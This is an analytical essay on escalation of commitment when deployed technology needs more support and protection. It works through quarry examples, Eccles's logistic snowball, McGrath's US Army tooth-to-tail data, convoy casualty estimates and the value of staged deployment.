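# Escalation of commitment when a deployed technology needs added infrastructure and protection

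## What escalation of commitment means when a technology is deployed in stages

Management researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more money, time or effort into a course of action despite good reason to give it up. More loosely, the term covers any commitment that grows because of an earlier one. For example, a quarry company buys a rock crusher for $400,000 to save labour and bolts it to the floor of a remote pit. The crusher needs more electricity than the site has, so the company pays $150,000 for a power line. Thieves strip copper cable from the line, and the company puts up a fence for $30,000. The thieves cut the fence, and by the second year the company is paying a night guard $60,000 a year to protect the crusher.

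The accounts would show that a $400,000 purchase had grown to $580,000 of equipment plus ongoing wages, but not whether the company had made a mistake. The company may have expected to need the power line from the start, and the fence may have paid for itself in a month. Or the stone may have turned out to be worthless, and the company may have kept guarding a crusher it should have shut down.

### The strict sense and the broad sense

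Researchers agree that escalation of commitment means persisting with a course of action that is going badly, but they differ on whether persisting must also be unwise. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, an encyclopedia entry, limit the term to cases where a decision maker invests further despite objective evidence that doing so is unwise. They exclude the many situations in which putting more into a failing investment is the best choice. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* similarly limits the term to cases where adding resources is no longer rational. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, define it more broadly as continued commitment to an initial choice despite increasingly negative outcomes. By that definition, a company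 that rightly keeps spending through a bad first year has still escalated. Brockner (1992), in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, describes a tendency to persist with failing courses of action, which leaves open how anyone knew at the time that the course was failing.

In the strict sense, escalation of commitment means continuing or enlarging a course of action after evidence that stopping would be better. This narrower definition is more useful for judging deployments because new equipment often disappoints at first, and a definition that included every project continued after a bad quarter would not distinguish stubbornness from patience.

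The narrower wording requires someone to define what counts as evidence. Rice (2010), in *Escalation of Commitment Behaviour*, a doctoral thesis that reviews the whole field, found that published definitions conflict on this and on much else. Some require news that points to definite failure, while others allow ambiguous news. They also differ over whether the decision maker must be free to quit, and whether only the person who made the first choice can escalate. That last restriction would exclude many deployments, since the directors who buy a crusher are seldom the people who hire the guard. The strict sense omits this restriction, so an organisation can escalate even when a different person makes each decision.

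In the broad sense, escalation is any growth in a commitment caused by earlier commitments. It does not require bad news or a mistake. This is closer to how people talk about wars. Rice distinguishes "traditional" escalation, in which one side intensifies its effort against an opponent, from the behaviour that management scholars study, and points out that the traditional kind needs no prior negative feedback and can be a first move as well as a reaction. The broad sense is wider still, because it also covers cases without an opponent, such as the quarry's power line.

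The two senses overlap, but neither contains the other. Rice uses the American war in Vietnam to show this. US troop numbers rose until 1968 and then fell until 1973. Rice argues that the war still fitted the management scholars' idea of escalation during the withdrawal, because Washington was continuing a course that had brought it regular and bloody setbacks. A commitment can shrink and still be one that its owners should have ended sooner, so its size is a poor guide to whether anybody is escalating in the strict sense. Even the direction of change depends on what one counts. In Rice's figures, troop numbers fall after 1968 and spending falls after 1969.

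### Supporting commitments, stages and two kinds of cost

A supporting commitment is a resource an organisation adds because something already deployed needs it to work or stay safe. The power line, the fence and the guard are supporting commitments. A second crusher would not be one, because the first runs without it.

Staged deployment means putting a capability into use in steps, with a decision before each one. A quarry might start with one pit, then expand to three, then to all of them. Governments have sent troops abroad this way, and companies have built networks this way. Some companies now also deploy AI agents in stages. These are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited human direction. According to Dhanda and colleagues, people can escalate when an initial choice leads to a series of actions that use up resources, negative feedback follows,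 and they then have an opportunity to continue or withdraw. Staged deployment builds in that opportunity before each step. But supporting commitments tend to arise between steps, so most of a deployment's growth can bypass these decisions. The quarry's directors may carefully review the purchase of a second crusher but never discuss the guard, whose wages come out of the site manager's budget.

A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. If nobody would buy the crusher second-hand, the whole $400,000 is sunk. If a dealer would pay $150,000 for it, only $250,000 is sunk, because the company can still recover the rest by stopping and selling it. Kelly and Milkman repeat the textbook rule, which is to ignore sunk costs and choose whatever pays best from now on.

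An exit cost is the loss that stopping would cause, in money, services, contracts or reputation. People confuse it with sunk cost because they cite both when arguing for carrying on, often in the same sentence ("we have put too much into this to walk away"). But an exit cost is still in the future, so a sensible decision maker counts it in full.

### Three kinds of growth that look alike from outside

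Companies foresee some of the support a technology will need. The company knows that the crusher will need a power line, budgets $150,000 for it and approves the full $550,000 in one decision. Its spending rises over the following year, but its commitment does not, because it committed the whole sum at the start. A budget or plan that predates the first decision would show that the company expected the extra cost. Managers' later assurances that they always expected it are much weaker evidence.

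Other support is unexpected but still worth paying for. Nobody at the company expected thieves. Once the cable has been stolen, the company can either spend $30,000 on a fence or leave the crusher idle, and it should buy the fence if doing so will save more than $30,000 of earnings. That holds even if the directors would never have opened the pit had they known about the thieves. Any fault lies in the original planning. Growth of this kind is escalation only in the broad sense.

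A company may also continue after evidence that stopping is better. Suppose a survey in the second spring shows that the remaining stone is too soft for road-building, and the company's only customers build roads. The crusher will lose money every month it runs, and closing the pit would cost less than those losses. The company renews the guard's contract anyway. Of the cases so far, only this one is escalation in the strict sense, and it would still be escalation if the company added nothing and let the existing contract continue.

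The quarry looks the same from outside in each case, with a crusher, a line, a fence and a guard. The cases differ in what the company knew and when. The same commitment can also move from one category to another without changing. For example, the company may be wrong to keep a guard in the second year even if it was right to hire him in the first.

### Three questions to put to a case

Sorting real cases takes three questions:

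1. Did the new commitment arise from the earlier one?
2. Had bad news about the course arrived?
3. Judged by future costs and benefits alone, was stopping better at that moment?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the growth is escalation in the broad sense. Escalation in the strict sense requires a yes to both the second and third questions, whatever the answer to the first.

Answering the question about origins requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If the law requires the quarry to keep a night guard because it also stores explosives, the guard's wages have nothing to do with the crusher. Answering the question about bad news requires dates and some judgement about what the news reflects, because one poor month may be due to the weather but a failed survey is not.

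Whether stopping was better is the hardest to establish, and Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, offer a way to set it out. They name four quantities: the expected benefits of completing a project (BC), the expected costs of completing it (CC), the expected benefits of stopping (BS) and the expected costs of stopping (CS). Benefits of stopping include salvage value, which is what the assets would fetch. Costs of stopping include closing costs. Their predictions for a sensible decision maker, outside the cases where the two sides balance, come down to one inequality. Continue if

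BC − CC > BS − CS

and otherwise withdraw. Both sides can be negative. Suppose the crusher has no resale value and will earn $50,000 next year before the guard's wages of $60,000, so that carrying on loses $10,000. Suppose too that the electricity company charges a $25,000 penalty if the quarry gives up its line before the year is out. Carrying on is the smaller loss, and the quarry should carry on. If the forecast drops to $20,000, carrying on loses $40,000, and the quarry should pay the penalty and leave.

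Bowen and Radzicki count sunk costs among the costs of stopping because they want to model how decision makers see their position. That may describe people accurately, but sunk costs must be removed from the inequality before it can test whether people chose well, because that money is gone whether they stop or continue.

Their main case, the Expo 86 world's fair in Vancouver, shows how much the correction matters. In April 1984 Jim Pattison, chairman of the fair's organising corporation, advised the premier of British Columbia to cancel it unless the building unions quickly accepted a settlement. He estimated that closing at once would mean a write-off of about $80 million and some lawsuits, against about $950 million for continuing to the end of 1985. He conceded that closing would embarrass the province abroad and hurt its prospects for investment. Comparing the two sums is misleading.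 A write-off is ordinarily money already spent, and therefore sunk; the exit costs were the lawsuits, the embarrassment and the lost investment. The $950 million also leaves out the fair's expected benefits. Planners expected it to take in $491 million in cash, and a consultant had forecast $2.8 billion of economic activity in the province. Whether stopping was better depended on how far one believed those forecasts.

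Whether persisting was reasonable also depended on whose costs and benefits were counted. Bowen and Radzicki include the political risks to the premier and his party. Those risks were real to the premier, but if a leader's embarrassment is counted at whatever value the leader gives it, nearly any decision to persist will seem reasonable. It is more sensible to count the costs and benefits to the organisation or the public that pays.

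### Why a bad outcome does not settle the matter

A bad outcome is weak evidence that a deployment should have been stopped. Suppose that in the guard's contract example, with the same $25,000 penalty for leaving, the crusher has a three in four chance of earning $120,000 over the coming year before the guard's wages, and a one in four chance of earning nothing because the good stone runs out at once. The expected earnings are $90,000 and the guard costs $60,000, so staying is clearly better than leaving. If the stone does run out, the company will lose $60,000 when it could have left for $25,000, and a later historian will see that it hired a guard for a machine that earned nothing more.

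Escalation can also turn out well. If the chance of good stone were one in ten, the expected earnings would be $12,000 and the company should leave. If it stayed and struck good stone, it would still have escalated in the strict sense. Collections of famous blunders rarely include such cases, so they are poor evidence of how often people who persist are wrong to do so.

We can judge whether a decision to continue was escalation of commitment from a record of what the decision makers knew when they made it, including forecasts, warnings and the price of the alternatives. Where the news was mixed, reasonable people could disagree about stopping, and sometimes nobody can now tell whether the decision was escalation.

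### Where the subject came from, and two neighbouring ideas

Research on escalation comes from several fields. Organisational psychologists date it from Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), which reports an experiment in which business students role-played investing a company's money. Game theorists came to it through the dollar auction, where the two highest bidders both have to pay. In military logistics, the American naval officer Henry Eccles used the term "logistic snowball" for the tendency of support activities to outgrow the forces they support. The psychologists mostly studied escalation in the strict sense and Eccles studied it in the broad sense, while the dollar auction can produce either. Because this work overlaps, the behaviour has many names, including "entrapment" and "too much invested to quit"; Rice counted 27 labels for it or something close to it.

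Escalation of commitment differs from mission creep, which is a widening of the goal, and from cost overrun, which is spending more than the estimate on the same goal. Either can happen in a project that managers are right to continue. Managers can also stay on budget and keep the same goal while continuing a project they should have abandoned.

The first formal cost projection for Expo 86 was $78 million, and the final operating budget was $802 million. Much of this tenfold increase was mission creep, because the organisers had meanwhile turned a modest fair about transport into a much larger one about transport and communications, with a former theme-park manager in charge. The increase is therefore weak evidence of anyone's skill at estimating. The projected operating deficit of $311 million is similarly ambiguous, since the organisers had chosen low ticket prices to draw repeat visits.

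Mission creep can also hide escalation in the strict sense. Rice argues that once the goal of a course of action has changed unacceptably, the old course has failed and ended, even if something very similar continues. For example, a quarry company might learn from a survey that its stone is too soft for roads, then announce that the crusher was really there to train apprentices. The company has received no bad news about this new goal, so continuing may not look like escalation. It should be judged by the goal it held when it received the survey.

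## How a deployed capability creates demand for support and protection

Whatever supports a deployed capability needs support too, so a deployment costs more than the things the capability itself needs. A night guard at a quarry, for example, needs a hut, a heater and a radio. Someone has to cover his days off, and a clerk has to add him to the payroll. The company would need none of this without the guard, and none of it directly helps to crush stone.

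Armed forces offer the clearest examples, because they often have to bring everything with them. Suppose an air force sends twelve aircraft to a bare airfield abroad. The aircraft need pilots, mechanics, fuel, bombs and spare parts. The pilots and mechanics need beds, meals, water and a clinic, so builders, cooks and medics follow. Trucks bring food and fuel from the port, and need their own drivers, mechanics and fuel. Once the site has several hundred people, it needs a headquarters to pay them, discipline them and allocate supplies.

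By now an enemy has good reason to attack the airfield, and the commander asks for guards. Guards need food, housing, medical care and ammunition, so the airfield needs more cooks, medics and trucks. The added traffic makes the road to the port a target as well, so the trucks need escorts.

A planner can estimate the demand for beds and meals from the number of people. The demand for guards is harder to estimate because it depends on what an opponent does, and one successful attack can double it.

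### The support multiplier

The arithmetic is simple if every unit of resources on the site, support included, needs the same amount of further support. Call that amount s. If s is 0.3, every ten people need three more to support them. A capability of size C then needs sC of support, that support needs s²C, and so on, so the total T is

T = C(1 + s + s² + s³ + …)

Multiplying both sides by s gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting the second series from the first leaves T − sT = C, and therefore

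T = C / (1 − s)

The support multiplier is the total divided by the capability, or 1/(1 − s). The formula holds only when s is below 1, because otherwise the successive rounds of support don't shrink towards zero.

If each person needs s = 0.3 supporters, 100 operators need 30 supporters, who need 9 more, who need about 3 more, and so on. The total comes to about 143 people, a multiplier of 1.43. With s = 0.6, the rounds are 60, 36, 22, 13 and so on, for a total of 250 and a multiplier of 2.5. Doubling s raises the number of supporters from 43 to 150. A planner who counts only the first round will be 13 people short in the first case and 90 short in the second.

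If s is exactly 1, each round of support is as large as the one before, and if s is above 1, each is larger. Either way, the total grows without limit. No army or company can provide unlimited support, so in practice people go without supplies, the capability works badly, or somebody scales it back. For example, if fuel trucks on a very long road each burn their whole load getting there and back, sending more trucks delivers no more fuel.

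Since T − C = sT, s is also the share of the total that consists of support. With s = 0.6, 150 of the 250 people, or 60%, are supporters. A force's average s and multiplier can therefore be calculated from a head count of its operators and supporters. The average is only a rough guide to how much support the next 100 operators would need. They may need less than the average suggests, since one kitchen may feed 200 people almost as easily as 100. They can also need more. According to the U.S. Army's *The "Clausewitz" of logistics*, a later account of Henry Eccles's work, logistics forces in forward areas become more self-consuming as they get larger.

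### Eccles's logistic snowball

Eccles saw support snowball in this way during the Second World War, when he served on the staff of the command that handled logistics for the US Pacific Fleet. In *Logistics in the National Defense* (1959), he called this snowball perhaps the book's most important thesis.

He gave three causes. Industrialisation had steadily raised the amount of support needed to create and sustain a modern fighting unit. Americans had a very high standard of living and, in his view, little discipline about supplies. Many commanders and planners did not understand the snowball, so they did nothing to control it. The second and third causes are faults, but the first would raise the need for support even in a force that wasted nothing.

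Eccles explained the mechanism by imagining a new overseas naval base that needed 100 man-days of work each day. He compared a base staffed by carefully selected, well-trained men, whom he called "Buck Rogers", with one staffed by ordinary wartime recruits, or "Joe Doaks".

| | Well-trained men | Ordinary recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Men needed for the work itself | 100 | 100 |
| Extra men to make up for inefficiency | 0 | 100 |
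| Extra men to cover sickness and accidents | 5 | 25 |
| Extra men to cover punishments and similar losses | 1 | 10 |
| Catering, hospital, police and general administration | 27 | 94 |
| Administration by officers | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 140 | 362 |

The recruits do half as much work per head, so the base needs another 100 of them. They also fall ill and get into trouble more often, so it needs 29 more. These 129 extra men need 93 more cooks, medics, police, clerks and officers. In total, a shortfall of 100 man-days leads to 222 extra men, all of whom need housing. Each man also requires six measurement tons (a unit of cargo space) of shipping to set up and another ton and a half every month.

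The overhead per worker rises too. The good base has 34 support and administrative staff for 106 workers, or about one for every three. The poor base has 127 for 235, or more than one for every two. If we treat the 100 men's work as the capability, s is about 0.29 in the good base and 0.72 in the poor one. The weapons, site and job are the same in both, so a high multiplier can come from the quality of the people and management as well as the technology.

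Eccles said that the table was fictitious, though he had built it from planning factors and usage data from the Second World War. He thought it conservative, because administrative overhead took somewhat more than 30% of the personnel even in well-run bases. That figure supports the left-hand column. His only support for the right-hand column was a remark that some base units had been so ineffective that they drained the fleet's logistics. The table therefore illustrates well how a snowball could work, but it is weak evidence of how large real ones were.

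Eccles's account of "fleet freight" is closer to a measurement. When a ship left an American base with some of its orders unfilled, the supply system often sent the goods after it as it moved from area to area, sometimes from Newfoundland to Iceland and finally to Australia. At the end of the war, thousands of tons lay undelivered on Guam. They had travelled for about 15 months, and workers had loaded and unloaded them about three times. The handling and paperwork took up scarce labour and clerical time, which slowed useful cargo. Eccles admitted that no complete records existed, but wrote that by the most optimistic guesses, no more than half of all fleet freight arrived in time to be of use.

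### Why too little support leads to too much

Eccles thought that keeping support small at the start often made the snowball worse. He argued that if planners provide far too little support for an operation, the eventual effort to correct the shortage will be lavish and wasteful.

A force that wins an early success but lacks fuel or ammunition cannot follow it up, so the campaign lasts longer and uses more supplies overall. Commanders then press for emergency help, which is expensive and usually leaves other commanders with less. In Eccles's view, the most lasting damage is to confidence. Commanders who have narrowly escaped disaster insist on never running short again, and people all along the chain of command raise their estimates of what they need.

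These increases compound. If a base needs 100 more support workers and three levels of command each add 20% to be safe, the request that reaches the top is for 173. If s is 0.6, the 73 surplus workers will need about 110 more people to support them.

Eccles took his examples from the Pacific, where the United States began the war badly short of bases. It improvised at first, then built huge bases at Noumea, Espiritu Santo, Manus, Guam and Samar. Memories of the early shortages greatly influenced the planners of the later bases. Some commanders in rear areas were reluctant to shrink their bases as the fighting moved towards Japan, so support grew near the front without shrinking in the rear. He also cited a huge overproduction of 20mm ammunition and a pile of surplus fuel tanks for fighter aircraft on Guam in early 1945.

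Not all of that surplus was a mistake. Nobody in 1944 knew when the war would end, and running out of ammunition is much worse than having some left over. Eccles accepted this, writing that it was absurd to expect "to kill the last enemy with the last bullet". However, he listed only cases in which over-supply followed a shortage. Some operations must have started short and recovered without excess, and without counting them we cannot tell how often a shortage leads to over-supply.

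Even so, the sequence is a particular danger for deployments that start small. Planners usually provide only enough support for the first stage. If the capability proves useful, demand rises before the support does, and the first sign of trouble is a shortage. The people deciding how much support to add must then act quickly, having just been through that shortage. It is better to work out in advance what the next stage would need and how long it would take to provide, but to buy it only when that stage goes ahead. Money spent at the start on support for the full deployment is wasted if the first stage fails.

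Eccles proposed making supply more reliable so that commanders would not feel the need to hoard. In the 1950s the American services began testing systems that used fast communications and air transport to send spare parts on request, which allowed smaller stocks overseas. He called this just a promising start, partly because the tests covered only some of the supply system.

Haste makes the indirect costs worse. In *Crash Programs and Logistic Snowball* (1961), a U.S. Naval Institute article, Eccles extended the idea from bases to emergency weapons programmes, and suggested that their indirect costs might rise even faster than their direct ones. A rushed programme needs technical staff who are already scarce, so it takes them from other programmes and drives up their pay. It also needs new tools, test facilities and a lot of overtime. Manufacturers often start making parts before anyone has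 properly tested a prototype. Other programmes, on fixed budgets, face higher prices and may be cut or cancelled, but these losses do not appear in the accounts of the programme that caused them. Eccles gave no figures and was arguing against such programmes, but the mechanism is not specific to the navy.

### How large the support share has been

Soldiers call the proportion of fighting troops to everyone else the tooth-to-tail ratio. McGrath (2007), in *The Other End of the Spear*, measured it for US Army deployments from 1918 to 2005. He used lists of the units in each theatre and sorted troops by their main job into combat, logistics, headquarters and administration, and "life support", which means running camps and services that do not directly support fighting units. He also sorted the troops within battalions and larger units, so an infantry battalion's cooks and mechanics did not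 count as combat troops.

The table gives his main results, with logistics and life support combined. The last column is the support multiplier, which is his total for each force divided by his number of combat troops.

| Force | Combat | Logistics and life support | Headquarters | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1918 | 53% | 39% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Europe, 1945 | 39% | 45% | 16% | 2.6 |
| Korea and Japan, 1953 | 33% | 43% | 24% | 3.1 |
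| Vietnam, 1968 | 35% | 35% | 30% | 2.8 |
| Germany, 1974 | 27% | 35% | 38% | 3.6 |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 30% | 42% | 28% | 3.3 |
| Iraq, January 2005 | 40% | 36% | 24% | 2.5 |
| Iraq with contractors and Kuwait, 2005 | 25% | 57% | 18% | 3.9 |

The share of soldiers in combat roles in Vietnam was typical, despite the war's reputation for having very few. McGrath puts it at 35% in his tables and 33% in his conclusions, close to his average of 32.5% for the period since 1941.

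McGrath's main conclusion is that the combat share has declined steadily since 1945, by about two percentage points per campaign. The evidence for a steady decline is thin, because the result depends on who is counted as part of the deployment. Of the 135,000 soldiers inside Iraq in January 2005, 40% were combat troops, about the same share as in Europe in 1945. Adding an estimated 58,000 civilian contractors lowers the share to 28%, and also adding the roughly 30,000 troops at the supply base in Kuwait lowers it to 25%. This adjustment is about as large as the whole change McGrath reports between 1945 and 2005. The same problem arises in Korea, where the combat share was 42% without the base in Japan and 33% with it.

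Contractors belong in the count because a contractor who cooks for soldiers does the same job as an army cook. But a fair comparison would also add civilians and local workers to the earlier forces. McGrath notes that German support held down the number of American logistics troops in Germany, so the 1974 multiplier of 3.6 is probably too low.

The sharp drop in the combat share between the two world wars is also doubtful. McGrath attributes it to the army's large-scale adoption of motor vehicles. But he counted all 241,613 army engineers outside the divisions in 1918 as combat troops, although some ran railways, and he says that part of this force probably belongs under logistics. Moving all of them there would cut the 1918 combat share to about 40% and nearly eliminate the drop. The true share is somewhere between that and McGrath's figure.

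McGrath counts troops who protect convoys as combat troops because they are there to fight. But in Iraq in 2005, two whole combat brigades defended large logistics bases and escorted the convoys that ran between them, which makes them supporting commitments in the chain. If each brigade had 3,735 soldiers, the standard size McGrath uses for the army's later reorganised brigades, counting them as support would raise the multiplier for Iraq from 3.9 to about 4.6. Unit lists also don't show which soldiers commanders borrow from fighting units for other work.

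The headquarters share rose from 8% in 1918 to 38% in Germany in 1974, then fell to 24% in Iraq, or 18% with contractors and Kuwait included. Logistics in War's *The headquarters snowball* (2017) applied Eccles's idea to the growth of headquarters, and the figures up to 1974 fit that reading. The later fall suggests that organisations can reverse the growth, although part of the fall may only reflect the addition of contractors to the total.

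### What it takes to protect supplies

People also die supplying and protecting a force. *Sustain the Mission Project* (Eady, Siegel and colleagues, 2009), a study for the US Army, estimated how many soldiers and civilians were killed or wounded while moving fuel and water in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In the study's planning scenario, a brigade of 3,972 soldiers used about 6,850 gallons of fuel a day. The convoy that supplied it had 16 supply trucks and 4 gun trucks. Each gun truck carried four soldiers and each supply truck had a gunman, so there were two armed guards for every supply truck. Two Apache attack helicopters covered between 20% and 40% of the route.

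For the 2007 financial year, Eady and colleagues estimated one casualty for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan and one for every 38.5 in Iraq. These estimates are rough. The army did not report how many convoys it ran, so the researchers divided the fuel delivered by the capacity of a typical convoy, using one from the Iraq scenario for both countries. This gave 897 full convoys for Afghanistan and 5,133 for Iraq. They also lacked separate casualty counts for fuel, so they assigned it half of all resupply casualties, which totaled 75 in Afghanistan and 263 in Iraq, because fuel made up about half of the average load. The results give a sense of scale, but they are not the odds that a given convoy would be attacked, since one bomb can injure several people.

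The study also gives an example of protection creating demand for more protection. Roadside bombs were destroying the army's light vehicles, so in many cases it replaced them with heavily armoured MRAPs. These protected their crews much better but burned significantly more fuel, which had to come by convoy. In the scenario, MRAPs also served as the gun trucks on the last two stages of the route, so some of the fuel went to the vehicles guarding it. Eady and colleagues still considered the MRAP an excellent short-term answer to the bombs, and did not try to calculate whether the extra convoys outweighed the lives it saved.

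A brigade that uses less fuel should need fewer trucks and therefore fewer escorts. The study projected that 20 brigades using 20% less fuel would suffer 70 fewer casualties over five years, but that figure is probably several times too high. The 20 brigades would use about 47 million gallons a year, or 9% of the fuel the army moved in Iraq in 2007. Nine percent of that year's 132 fuel-related casualties is about 12, so a 20% saving would avoid two or three casualties a year, or about 12 over five years. The researchers' figure was higher because they calculated their casualty rate as if each gallon made one journey, then applied that rate separately to each of the four stages of the route.

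They also considered a pipeline to replace the first 225 miles of road. It would remove about 18 convoys a year per brigade from that stretch, but it would need troops to guard it, and their estimate leaves out any casualties among those troops.

*Army Sees Smart Energy as Mission Critical* (2013) quotes Katherine Hammack, then an assistant secretary of the army, as saying that one in every 46 convoys in Afghanistan suffered a casualty. This rate is lower than the 2009 study's, but it does not show that convoys had become safer, because the two figures measure different things. Hammack's is the share of all convoys that suffered any casualty, whereas the 2009 study divided casualties by an estimated number of full fuel convoys. Hammack also said that an estimated 20% of casualties in Afghanistan occurred during resupply, while the 2009 study put resupply at 10–12% of total army casualties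 across both wars. By either estimate, a substantial share of the casualties were people who were there to supply others.

### More capable weapons or more waste

A large support share does not necessarily mean waste. An army that gave up its tanks, aircraft and radios would have a larger combat share but be much weaker. Eccles concedes this in his first cause of the snowball, and he quotes with approval an observer of the Normandy planning who said that an army meaning to advance faster and strike harder needed a larger administrative tail. On this view, support is part of an army's fighting capability, and the ratio of fighters to supporters is a poor measure of its strength.

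McGrath has some evidence that deployed equipment creates demand for support. The M1 tank needed three times as much fuel as the M60 it replaced, and the minimum stock of repair items and spare parts rose by a fifth between 1970 and 1991. But the logistics share of the force rose by only about 5% over the same period, and support per unit of equipment may even have become more efficient.

Forces are best compared by what each can do as a whole for its total cost. Combat troops made up 39% of the force in Europe in 1945 and 25% in Iraq on the widest count. For a force of the same size to have equal fighting power, each combat soldier in Iraq would have to be about one and a half times as effective as one in 1945. That does not seem like much to expect after sixty years of new weapons, but McGrath did not measure effectiveness, and the wars differed so much that it is hard to say what a fair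 measure would be.

His data do show that support is a large part of any such deployment. In every case since 1941, at least 60% of the force had jobs other than fighting, so a budget that covers only the fighting troops will be short by more than half. The data also show no sign of runaway growth, since the multiplier stayed between about 2.5 and 4 across those deployments even as the equipment changed almost completely.

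The figures cannot show how much of the support the weapons required and how much came from poor management, because both look the same in a list of units. They are also averages for whole theatres, so a commander cannot use them to work out how much support one more squadron would bring with it. To separate necessary support from waste, researchers would need to compare forces that did the same job with the same equipment but different amounts of support. Eccles compares two bases in this way, but both are hypothetical.

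## Why each further step can pay while the whole loses

Organisations usually approve supporting commitments one at a time, as each need appears. Each decision uses the same test as the decision about whether to keep the crusher. Continuing is worthwhile if the remaining expected benefit, minus the remaining cost, exceeds the value of stopping after exit costs. An organisation can apply this test correctly at each stage and still lose a lot of money overall.

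### A conveyor that costs more than it is worth

Suppose the quarry company decides to build a conveyor from the pit to the road. It expects the conveyor to cost $70,000 and to be worth $100,000 once complete. An unfinished conveyor is worth nothing, and the company can stop at any time without penalty, so the value of stopping is always zero.

After the company has spent $30,000, its engineers discover that the motors need a stronger power supply, which costs $45,000. The rest of the original work costs $40,000, so the company would have to spend another $85,000 to finish. Finishing brings in $100,000, a gain of $15,000 over stopping, so the company continues and spends another $40,000. Then thieves start taking copper from the motors, and fences and alarms will cost $50,000. Finishing now costs another $95,000, which is still $5,000 less than it brings in, so the company finishes the job.

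| Decision (thousands of dollars) | Already spent | Left to pay | Gain from continuing | Overall result if finished | Overall result if stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 70 | 30 | +30 | 0 |
| Power supply | 30 | 85 | 15 | −15 | −30 |
| Protection | 70 | 95 | 5 | −65 | −70 |

The company has paid $165,000 for something worth $100,000, although it ignored sunk costs at every step. Its last decision was right even in hindsight, since stopping then would have lost $70,000 instead of $65,000. The earlier decision to pay for the power supply added $35,000 to the loss. If the company had expected the thieves by then, it would have counted $135,000 in remaining costs and stopped with a loss of $30,000.

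It did not need to be sure about the thieves. If p is the chance that the $50,000 need will appear, continuing after the first surprise is worth

15 − 50p

in thousands of dollars, which is negative once p is above 0.3. A company that has just found its estimate $45,000 too low should take a 30% chance of another large bill seriously, and records of similar projects could help it put a figure on p.

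Spending also increases the size of the next unexpected need the company would accept, because each dollar paid towards the original work leaves less to pay and so raises the gain from finishing. Just before the thieves arrived, the company had $45,000 left to pay for a benefit of $100,000, so it would have accepted any new need below $55,000. This can continue indefinitely. If every $40,000 of spending brings a new need for $40,000, the company will have $85,000 left to pay at every review, and continuing will always seem to gain $15,000. This is the case of s = 1 in the support multiplier. Any sensible manager would notice after a few rounds that the cost forecasts were always too low.

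Northcraft and Wolf (1984), in *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs*, proposed judging projects by the expected rate of return on their remaining costs. Their measure accounts for the timing of payments. Without that adjustment, the conveyor's return is 43% at the start, 18% after the first surprise, 122% just before the second, and 5% after it. Northcraft (1986) points out that small finishing costs often earn large returns late in a project, even when the project never recovers its original outlay.

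The value of stopping should include the best alternative use of the money, which the example leaves out. If the company could earn 10% by investing the $95,000 elsewhere over the same period, it would gain $9,500, compared with $5,000, or about 5%, from finishing the conveyor.

### A simulated manager who never stops

Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, built a computer model of a manager who loses money in much this way. The manager starts a 48-month project, expecting it to cost $500,000 and bring in $750,000, but throughout the project each further unit of resources costs more than it earns. The manager continuously updates both forecasts, gradually shifting weight from the original estimates to actual results. After month 17, the expected total cost exceeds the expected total benefit. The manager still carries on to the end, because finishing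 looks like a smaller loss than stopping.

Radzicki and colleagues conclude that escalation can occur without any decision error, and that the manager's only fault was not knowing the future. That seems too generous, because the manager follows a reasonable rule but is too slow to give up an old forecast. Exit costs explain little of the persistence, since in the equations they never exceed $25,000, while the project's final cost is about $1.3 million. Past losses count against both choices, and they would cancel out if the forecast of the final total included them in full. It doesn't, because the manager still gives some weight to the $500,000 estimate after spending has passed that amount.

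In *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, Adner (2007) uses the phrase "rational escalation in the presence of sunk costs" for a process that can arise when the reasoning behind a first investment no longer matches later decisions. Such growth in commitment is escalation in the broad sense, but not necessarily the strict one.

### What the right to stop is worth

Staging a project can prevent some of these losses. Suppose the company plans conveyors for all its pits, and the conveyors together would be worth $100,000. It must first build a pilot conveyor for $10,000, which will reveal whether the others will cost $30,000 or $120,000 in total. The two costs are equally likely.

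If the company commits to the whole plan in advance, it expects to pay $10,000 for the pilot plus an average of $75,000 to finish, so the plan is worth $15,000. If it keeps the right to stop, it will finish only when the remaining cost is $30,000, and gain $70,000. Half the time it will stop and gain nothing. Its average gain is $35,000, and subtracting the cost of the pilot leaves $25,000. The plan is worth $10,000 more with the right to stop because the company has a one in two chance of avoiding a $20,000 loss.

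An exit cost of X thousand dollars reduces the value of the staged plan from $25,000 to 25 − X/2 thousand dollars, as long as X is below 20. Above that, stopping costs more than finishing at a loss, so the company will finish whatever the pilot reveals, and the plan is worth $15,000 whether or not it is staged. Supporting commitments can remove some or all of the advantage of staging. If the electricity company will supply the pilot only under a contract with a $12,000 cancellation fee, the fee alone reduces the plan's value from $25,000 to $19,000.

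The pilot in this example is also part of the finished system. If it produced only information, the company could skip it, commit to everything at once and expect to gain $25,000, as much as under the staged plan.

The pilot also needs to be accurate. Suppose it is right only 80% of the time. The expected remaining cost is then $48,000 after good news and $102,000 after bad news, so stopping after bad news saves just $2,000. The staged plan is worth $16,000, only $1,000 more than committing in advance. Below about 78% accuracy, the company should finish the project regardless of the pilot's result, so the right to stop is worth nothing. Accuracy matters because real assets have no share price that managers can check. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* identifies this as a difficulty in applying options to real assets. It also cites a warning that managers may drop options that would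 have given their firms an advantage.

The company building the first conveyor could also stop at any time, but it got the bad news after it had spent much of the money. Staging works best when an early, cheap step reveals the costs of later ones. A pilot may show how much power is needed fairly well, because each motor draws about the same amount. It is likely to show less about the need for guards, because ten conveyors may well attract thieves who would ignore one.

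### Whether firms use the right to stop

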